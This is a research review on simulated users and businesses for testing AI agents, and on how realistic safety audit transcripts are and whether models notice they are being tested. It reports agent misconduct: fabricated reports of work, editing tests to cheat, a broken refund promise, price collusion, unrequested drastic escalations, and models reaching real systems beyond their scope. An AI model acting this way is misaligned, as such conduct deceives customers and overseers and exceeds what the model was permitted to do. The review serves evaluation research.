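They combined the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four describe the customer's behaviour: communication style, how they give out information, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If M is the simulator's figure for a count and H is the human one, the score is

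100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 2/30, or about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%, which gives a score of 48.

The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match the ratings people give in a survey after each conversation.

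People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another, so this is the realistic maximum. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A selection of the results shows how little the index has to do with general capability:

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Communication style | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 |
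| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 39.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 44.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 32.6 | 13.9 |

Within OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models generally simulated customers more realistically, but this often didn't hold for other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the much newer and stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13 points, and the small Qwen2.5-7B beat Claude Opus 4 by ten. Training a model to imitate users didn't reliably help either. Four small models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2, although the 9-billion-parameter simulator in *MIMESIS* did well on that paper's own, different index. Zhou and colleagues think the four models had trouble following complicated role-play instructions.

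This is further evidence against the strict version of the recursion claim. Most of the models that played customers would have been worse agents than GPT-5.2, but the weaker models were not generally worse at playing customers. A customer simulator mainly needs to be able to behave like an ordinary shopper, who may be vague, forget an order number or reply in two words. Developers train their assistants to do the opposite, which may be why extra capability often didn't help.

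The index should not be the only guide to choosing a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores among general-purpose models, mostly because it doesn't write or react like a person, but its calibration error is as low as that of humans. An evaluator estimating a success rate should prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1. The behaviour scores matter more when testing how the agent treats a rude or confused customer.

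### Why simulated customers are easier

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode".

In one example, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The customer simulated by GPT-4o answers in full sentences, says it doesn't remember the order number, and later confirms the exact item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The conversation takes three turns. The human customer types a name and a postcode, gets an error, tries a user ID instead, and isn't sure which order it was when the agent asks. That conversation takes eight turns. The agent has to ask better questions to help the human customer, so the simulated one tests less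 of its ability.

Again, prompting did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to give out information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, the calibration error rose from 18 points to 29, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. A prompt like this can reduce one unrealistic behavior, but it doesn't specify how often real people behave in each way.

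The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's average rating for how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than people's on the survey's three-point scale. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic check has problems of its own. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. In a third of those it marked as successes, they thought the agent had failed or had only partly succeeded. Some of these disagreements are the check's fault. For instance, it accepts only one final state of the database, so an agent that solves the problem in another valid way gets no credit. But people can be wrong as well, since a customer can't see the database and may not notice a refund to the wrong card. The comparison of 63.6% with 77.8% therefore measures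 how the customer affects one particular score, which is only loosely related to whether customers are happy.

Both studies probably understate the difference between simulators and real customers. The participants were paid to play a role and had no money or luggage at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which the participant hadn't followed the instructions well enough. That is a reasonable check on paid workers, but it may have removed some of the most confusing customers. In the 50 tasks used to test the new prompt, people expressed emotion in only 1.3% of their messages, the same rate as the simulator with the old prompt. Real travellers with a serious booking problem would presumably express emotion more often.

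This matters most for tests of an agent's tendencies, such as how often it lies to angry customers. Neither the simulated customers nor the paid participants provide much evidence about how often real customers are angry or what they do next.

Developers who have records of real customers can train a simulated customer on them. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, did this with 72,296 real telephone calls that marketed financial products. Their simulated customer gave shorter and more colloquial replies than general-purpose models, and sales agents scored lower with it on rare kinds of request. The lower scores show that this customer is harder to deal with, but the researchers would also need the agents' scores with real people to show that the difficulty is realistic.

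All these conversations are short. Those in *Lost in Simulation* averaged about 15 turns, and the marketing calls averaged seven. A simulated customer who is slightly too cooperative for 15 turns makes an agent's score somewhat too high. A business deals with the same people for months, so the customer's patience, memory and habits also matter.

### Five office workers for a week

In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can simulate people over a whole working day. They put 11 cameras in a four-room office for one working week and recorded 43 hours of video. Of the 55 people on video, they analysed the five who were there most, each for about four days and about seven hours a day. They labelled everything these people did as one of six activities: using a computer, talking, eating,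 taking a break, using a phone, or being out of the room.

They then simulated the five people in a text description of the same office, eight hours at a time. Each simulated person had a memory, made a plan for the day, and chose one activity after another. The researchers compared six ways of telling the simulator about the person:

- only a name and pronouns
- a profile that the person had written
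- a profile with habits that a language model inferred from the recordings
- a profile and two complete days of the person's recorded activities
- a profile and statistics from the recordings, which chose the next activity in place of the language model
- a combination of the inferred profile, the language model's choices and the statistics

The statistics determined the probability of each activity, given the previous one and the time of day, and how long each activity lasted. The researchers ran every method three times with each of three language models.

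To compare simulated and real days, they mostly used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The averages were:

| Measure | Real days | Four methods without statistics | Statistics only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence in how people divided the day | – | 0.19–0.24 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Divergence in which activity followed which | – | 0.31–0.36 | 0.107 | 0.091 |
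| Changes of activity per day | 26.7 | about 12–16 | about 65 | 59 |
| Variation between one person's days | 0.097 | 0.043–0.064 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

The methods with statistics did far better on the first two measures, and better on runs of three or four activities and within each two-hour part of the day. This advantage is less impressive because the statistics came from the same recordings that the researchers used for the comparison, so they in effect gave the simulator the share of the day each person spends at the computer.

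Even with the statistics, the simulated workers changed activity more than twice as often as the real ones, and each of their days was much like the last. Without the statistics, they changed activity too rarely, and their days still varied less than real ones. One likely reason for the overly frequent changes is that the statistics used only the current activity and the time, so they couldn't represent someone who goes back to the same report after every interruption until it's finished.

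On most measures, simulated workers with detailed profiles were about as far from the real workers as those with only a name. Group averages matched the real data better than individual simulated workers did, because one worker having too many meetings could offset another having too few.

Results at different time scales matter for any simulated business. An evaluator who checked only the daily totals would approve the simulator, even though the simulated person has almost no quiet hours, and then use it to test an agent that must find a quiet hour in someone's day.

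Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that five people in one office are too few to generalise from. Their simulation also has no AI agent that changes what people do. They point out that recordings show what people did but not why, so a simulator that matches the recordings may still be wrong under new conditions. For an agent test, accuracy under new conditions matters more than matching the recordings. An evaluator may know when an office manager normally has lunch without knowing what she will do when an agent cancels her meetings.

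### Running a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts simulated customers and suppliers into a business that runs for months of simulated time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, published it in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine, which has a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or about 1,000 steps if the agent and the environment take turns, and ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days. A run took five to ten hours of real time.

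The simulator mixes code with language models:

- **Money, stock and time.** Ordinary code keeps track of these.
- **Customers.** A formula decides how many units of each product they buy. GPT-4o sets three numbers for each product in advance: a reference price, the normal daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales respond to a change in price. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some random noise.
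- **Suppliers.** GPT-4o writes their emails, using information about the real company from a web search.
- **Physical work.** A second AI agent restocks the machine and collects the cash when the main agent tells it to.

Suppose GPT-4o gives a drink a reference price of $2, normal sales of six a day, and a 1.5% fall in sales for each 1% increase in price. At $2.20, sales fall by 15% to about five a day. The formula can produce a sales figure for any price, but the simulated customers can't complain, haggle or ask for something the machine doesn't stock.

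Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once:

| Agent | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

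These models are now old, but their results still show how much runs can vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in three of its five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,360. An evaluator who ran the test only once might have concluded that the model was an excellent manager or that it couldn't sell anything.

Most bad runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They were due later in the day, so the attempt to restock failed. A person would have waited until the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, the last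 of which set a one-second deadline.

The agents reasoned badly in these runs, but the simulator may have made the consequences worse. It generated replies only from real wholesalers' addresses, so nobody answered the agent's messages to its imaginary executives or to the FBI. Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, it received the same automatic instruction to continue its mission. In a real company, someone would probably have told it to check the storeroom. The simulation therefore shows that the agents could make this mistake, but not how long it would have lasted in a real business.

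Andon Labs released a longer and harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It covers a full simulated year. Suppliers may quote inflated prices, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. *AutoVend* (2026) also describes Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents each run a machine. An agent in Arena can face equally capable rivals, as a chess agent does when it plays a copy of itself, but these rivals don't compete as human shopkeepers would.

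Scores have risen a great deal. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, again starting with $500, ended the year with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. Some of Opus's methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and in Arena it agreed on prices with its rivals. These are important findings about the model's tendencies, but whether such methods are profitable depends on the simulator. A real customer who doesn't get a promised refund might complain to the bank or warn colleagues, and the final balance is realistic only if simulated customers do this about as often.

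### Running a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, the company's chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

Anthropic's account of the first phase includes some failures like those in Vending-Bench. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also imagined a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, and became hostile when a real employee pointed this out. It then said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. When employees explained that an AI system couldn't do that, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. The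 Vending-Bench agents that wrote to the FBI had also formed a false belief about the business and then escalated. In the real shop, Claudius returned to normal within about a day, after deciding the episode had been an April Fool's joke.

The shop lost money, and its costliest failures came from Claudius's dealings with customers. Employees asked for discounts over Slack, and Claudius often agreed, or gave things away. One customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. Another employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a fashion for metal cubes, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

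The original Vending-Bench couldn't have shown any of this, because it modeled customers with a formula. Simulated customers like those in τ-bench could have asked for a discount. But if they are as polite and cooperative as the two studies found, they seem unlikely to have started a trend of ordering tungsten, and they might not have kept asking for discounts until the agent gave in.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools for tracking customers, costs and stock. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent acting as chief executive was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for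 lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Customers continued to find weaknesses. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a price fixed in advance, and the agents supported the idea until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had a version of the machine in their newsroom, persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and left it more than $1,000 in debt. Someone writing a simulated customer would think of few of these requests. However, the reporters were deliberately trying to break the system, and an agent that sells to the public will meet some people like that, but probably not as many at once.

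Vending-Bench and Project Vend differ in too many ways to show how accurately the simulation predicted the real shop's results. The early simulated results came from different models, and the real shop had different tools, products and customers. Each model had five simulated runs, but each version of the real shop ran only once, and its operators changed the models and tools along the way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulated results varied so widely between runs that one real run would be weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy, even if everything else had matched.

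The real shop was also partly simulated. In the first phase, the agent's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The two tests were also not independent, since Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to make Vending-Bench 2 more difficult. If the newer simulation reproduces a failure from the shop, that may be because its designers had already seen it there.

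A properly paired trial would give the same model the same tools, stock and starting money in simulated and real shops, and run several of each. The designers would also have to finalize the simulated customers before the real ones arrived, so that they couldn't copy real requests, such as one for a tungsten cube, into the simulation.

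## Tests of whether simulated transcripts can be told from real ones

Researchers can show a judge, usually a language model, one transcript from a simulated test and one from real use, and ask which is real. This check uses records they already hold, so it is quicker than a paired trial of real and simulated shops, which would take months. The two transcripts don't have to cover the same task, which helps with situations that hardly ever occur in real use, such as an agent learning that a newer model is about to replace it. The check is also directly relevant to evaluation awareness, because an agent can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it suspects that it is in one.

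### How Petri builds a test

Most of this research uses Petri, the open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A Petri test, or audit, works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation to set up. One seed asks for a coding assistant with a queue of small jobs, which then sees an alert that a new model will replace it.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the tested model's instructions, defines its tools and plays the user.
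3. The tested model, called the target, responds. When it uses a tool, no code runs, and the auditor makes up the result.
4. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse.

The auditor is therefore a simulator that also steers the target towards the behaviour the researcher wants to study. These two tasks can conflict, because a simulated user who keeps pressing for something improper may be useful for the test but unlike any real user.

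Petri's realism filter is a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) measured how often targets said they suspected a test. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced that rate by a median of 37%, rewritten seeds alone by 22%, and the two together by 47%.

The filter can't remove every clue that a transcript is simulated. A better simulator would avoid clues from the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, but other clues come from the task itself. An assistant with unusual authority and access to incriminating files is in a suspicious situation even if every detail is right, and the test would have no purpose without the files.

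### What a win rate proves

The realism win rate, w, is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript as the real one. The judge's accuracy is a = 1 − w. When w is 50%, the judge does no better than chance.

Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real transcripts, taken as wholes. The overlap argument from the coupling proof shows how d limits the judge:

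1. The two distributions overlap on a share 1 − d of their probability. With probability (1 − d)², both transcripts in a pair come from this overlap.
2. In that case, both are draws from the same distribution. If the researchers show them in random order, even a perfect judge is right only half the time.
3. In all other cases, the judge is right at most every time.

Its accuracy is therefore at most

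a ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

Dropping the last term gives a simple floor, d ≥ a − 1/2. Solving the full inequality gives a higher one:

d ≥ 1 − √(2w).

For example, if the win rate is 10%, the distance is at least 0.40 by the simple formula and at least 0.55 by the full one. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of methods for detecting machine-written text, gives the same limit for detectors that score one text at a time and credits it to Sadasivan and colleagues.

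A win rate above 50% also shows that simulated and real transcripts differ, with the simulated ones looking more realistic to the judge. If the judge is wrong 83% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 83% of the time, so d is at least 0.42.

No win rate gives an upper limit on d, because a judge that guesses at random gets 50% even if every simulated transcript is obviously fake. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the best possible judge compares how likely a text is under each of the two distributions. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for real transcripts, so researchers never know how far their judge falls short of the best one.

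This is unfortunate because an evaluator mainly needs an upper limit on d. If simulated and real runs cover the same tasks and d is below 0.05, the simulated success rate is within 5 percentage points of the real one. Knowing that d is above 0.05 doesn't limit the error in the simulated rate, or even prove that there is one, because some differences between transcripts don't affect success.

More text also helps the judge. *On the Possibilities* points out that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If d is 0.19 for a single transcript, it is at least 1 − (1 − 0.19²)^50, or 0.84, for a batch of 100 independent transcripts that are all simulated or all real. The steps of one long rollout are not independent, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly. But an agent that remembers a hundred earlier sessions has far more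 evidence than a judge who reads one.

### Giving the simulator real material

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested whether an auditor simulates coding work better if it has real material to copy. The researchers gave the auditor an indexed library of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, and tools to search it.

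The main experiment used five scenarios in which the target had to fix a bug. One of the tests it had to pass was impossible, and the user told it not to change the tests, so the researchers could see if it would cheat by changing them. They ran ten audits per scenario, each with at most 60 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target. It also judged the transcripts against real sessions from Kissane's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

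The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The lower bound on the distance fell from about 0.45 to 0.17 by the simple formula and from 0.70 to 0.19 by the full one. This shows that the library removed many of the clues this particular judge had been using. It doesn't prove that the distance itself fell by as much, or at all, because a distance of 0.9 is compatible with all four bounds.

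With the library, the judge's reasoning complained much less often that a transcript was "too clean", and less often about unrealistic users or artificial pressure. However, it complained slightly more often about inconsistent tool results. The researchers think this is because the real codebases made the environments more complicated, so the auditor had more to keep track of. A longer task would presumably also make it harder to keep tool results consistent.

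The simulator's capability also mattered. On three ordinary coding tasks with no temptation to cheat, Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5, with or without the library, though the library helped both models.

The library helped much less in a scenario where the target could tamper with its own shutdown. Even with it, the win rate against a mixture of real coding sessions and chats stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated real chats about harmful subjects as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, so a low win rate can result from an alarming subject rather than poor simulation by the auditor.

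The library approach also failed for simulated people. The researchers gave the auditor a file of messages from real users in unusual or vulnerable situations to inspire tests of flattery, but the messages it wrote were barely more realistic. Unlike a codebase, a real user's message can't be copied into a test, because it fits only that user's situation.

### Paying for realism with computing power

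Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried a more general approach called critique refinement. The auditor drafts its next action, and a copy of the target explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. In the main setting, the auditor starts with four drafts and revises each twice, and a knockout tournament then selects one of the four chosen versions.

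Producing one action this way takes 31 model calls (12 drafts and revisions, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons), so a simulator would need 31,000 calls for a task of 1,000 steps.

The researchers ran 149 seeds with each of four targets, for up to 30 auditor turns. A copy of the target also served as the final judge. The last two columns apply the full formula to their win rates:

| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Minimum distance, ordinary Petri | Minimum distance, critique refinement |
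|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The win rates of the first three models roughly tripled or more, but all four stayed well below 50%. Targets also said they suspected a test about half as often, although GPT-5.5 had rarely said so before.

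The win rate rose only about linearly as computing power increased exponentially. If each doubling added four percentage points, going from 10% to 50% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the computing power. Even that may be too little, because in longer trials of another version of the method, the win rate stopped rising at a different level for each target.

How the auditor uses the extra computing power also matters. With Sonnet 4.6, revising one draft up to 16 times raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of several unrevised drafts barely helped. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each revision builds on earlier corrections, while new drafts tend to repeat the auditor's usual mistakes.

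Another experiment in the same paper tests the recursion problem almost directly. It kept Opus 4.7 as the auditor and varied the target model, which again also served as the judge. Ordinary Petri's win rate was 66% with Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. Critique refinement raised these to 83%, 35% and 11%. The same simulator was much less convincing to the stronger models, which supports the idea that an evaluator needs a better simulator to keep a better agent from noticing the test. The experiment doesn't show that simulated results become less accurate, because that depends on how the agent acts when it suspects a test. The sample is also small, with three models from one company, and newer models may have been trained on more text about Petri.

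Critique refinement can make an audit more realistic by removing the awkward situation the audit was supposed to create. With GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the purpose of the seed 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. Win rates still rose among audits that stayed close to their seeds, so drift from the seed doesn't explain the whole improvement.

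When the target is both critic and judge, the auditor optimises its actions for the same model that later scores them, so the win rate might rise more with that judge than with others. Optimising for the target is partly the right aim when testing for evaluation awareness, because the target is the model that mustn't notice the test. But it also gives the target some influence over its own test. A model with the goal of detecting tests could recommend changes that its other copies would recognise as marks of a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no evidence of this, but they didn't investigate it in detail.

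They also asked whether longer audits would be a better use of the computing power. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it backtrack and try different approaches. The worst behaviour it found was worse than with critique refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. The selected transcripts were three to five times as long as ordinary ones, which the researchers think may have made them easier to recognise as simulated. If so, other long simulated tasks could have the same problem, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of length.

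### Putting the target in its real software

Ordinary Petri imitates a coding agent's scaffold, including the reminders the scaffold occasionally inserts. Ahlqvist and colleagues' second method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), uses a real scaffold, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between the scaffold and the target. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

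On 24 coding seeds, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three targets were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. Critique refinement also reduced how often targets said they suspected a test, which DISH alone did not. Together, the two methods cut Opus 4.7's score on this measure from 0.31 to 0.01.

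Opus 4.7's low score is hard to interpret. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so how often it states a suspicion is a lower limit on how often it has one. Asking a judge directly to find the test gives something closer to an upper limit, because the question prompts the judge to look for clues. With these methods, stated suspicion fell almost to zero, but the judges could still pick out most of the tests.

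Most of the seeds described dramatic situations, so a judge could have recognised many audits from the subject alone. To rule this out, the researchers took the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, each method on its own had a win rate below 20%. The average distance between simulated and real sessions on the same task was therefore at least 0.37 by the full formula. These win rates are better evidence about the simulator than the others because the simulated and real sessions had the same task. Some of the difference could still come from the target model if a different model worked on the original session.

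### How much depends on the judge

Language models asked which of two transcripts is real can change their answer when the order is swapped. In spring 2026, researchers tested this with simulated transcripts from ten Petri audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and ten real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Sonnet 4.5 picked the simulated transcript as real 30 to 43 percentage points more often when that transcript came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

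Showing each pair of transcripts in both orders keeps position bias from favouring one side, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always picks the second transcript would score exactly 50%, so position bias makes simulations look more realistic than they are. The lower bound on the distance between simulated and real transcripts is still valid, but it is lower than a less biased judge would give. It would be invalid if the simulated transcript always came second.

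The judges also rated each transcript separately for realism, from 0 to 10. Every simulated transcript had a lower average rating than every real one, which would correspond to a win rate of 0%. When the same judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rates were 28–45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4–7% with Opus 4.5. By the full formula, Sonnet's win rates prove a distance of only 0.05 to 0.25, while Opus's prove a distance of about 0.63 to 0.70 for the same ten audits. An evaluator who used only Sonnet could have concluded that the simulations were nearly perfect.

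Rating each transcript separately isn't a reliable replacement for comparing them in pairs. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. The study that found the position bias therefore recommends balancing the order and using the win rate alongside other measures. Its sample was small, and both judges were Anthropic models.

Another precaution is to score real transcripts with the same judge. Lim and Neo (2026) did this with public records of coding sessions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor continue it for at most three exchanges with the target. The judge then compared the results with 30 other real sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that Petri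 built from scratch.

The 43% figure is a better benchmark than 50% because it reflects the judge's biases about real sessions. The comparison is still easy for the simulator. Three exchanges give it little chance to contradict itself, and much of each continued transcript is real, so a judge could overlook a few invented turns at the end. A harder test would show the judge only the invented ending and the real ending of the same session.

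### Whether realism changes conduct

If models behave better when they suspect a test, more realistic tests should reveal more misconduct. The experiments so far don't show a consistent effect.

In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, the win rate rose sevenfold, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the difference was within a large margin of error. Suspicion may not affect this kind of cheating, or the tests may still not have been realistic enough. The judge could identify them about two-thirds of the time, and a cautious model might misbehave only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

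Critique refinement had opposite effects on different models. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that scores for concerning behaviour rose somewhat for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell somewhat for GPT-5.5. But the method had also changed the tests. It made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer, and the targets responded differently to these changes:

- **Sonnet 4.6** had refused many openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits. In the realistic ones, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after noting the problem in its reasoning.
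- **Opus 4.8** more often flattered users who pushed back, and reported work it hadn't done. Longer tasks gave it more opportunities for false reports.
- **GPT-5.5** had got much of its original score from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when no responsible person was available. The realistic audits usually provided someone to contact, so it raised the problem with them instead.

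These changes could have occurred without any shift in evaluation awareness. Sonnet might have agreed to the subtler requests because it no longer suspected a test, or because they were harder to recognise as harmful. Petri's earlier improvements had a similar problem. After Anthropic made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, and transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold the request and the opportunity constant and change only the clues that the setting is artificial.

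Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that misconfigured tests had let Claude models reach the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and at first they treated what they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 later recognised that its target was real but continued, reasoning in two of four runs that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was not, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. An unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also notes that test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic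 target doesn't by itself show that a model has left the simulation. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that when Anthropic questioned this model, it described its target as built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. A realism judge would not detect the second belief, because it concerns what the model is allowed to do, not whether the setting is real.

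Even with real internet access, it can be hard to tell why a model behaved well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, deliberately connected one of its cybersecurity tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Researchers could try to find out by suppressing the models' awareness of being evaluated, a possible remedy listed in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, and rerunning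 the test. If the newer models then behaved as Mythos 5 had, training alone would not explain their better behaviour.

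## Simulations built from deployment records and checked after release

A realism judge can't show how often a model misbehaves in real use. That requires predicting the rate, releasing the model and comparing the prediction with the observed rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the models behind ChatGPT.

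Their method, Deployment Simulation, relies on resampling, which means taking a recorded conversation up to some point and letting a new model continue it. It works as follows:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misconduct that nobody was tracking.
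4. A language model grades each response for the known kinds. The share of responses that show a given kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, the same grader labels real responses from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This avoids most of the difficulty of simulating people, because no simulated user has to reply. Everything the new model reads comes from a real conversation, except the results of its own tool calls.

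Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though the true rate is twice as high.

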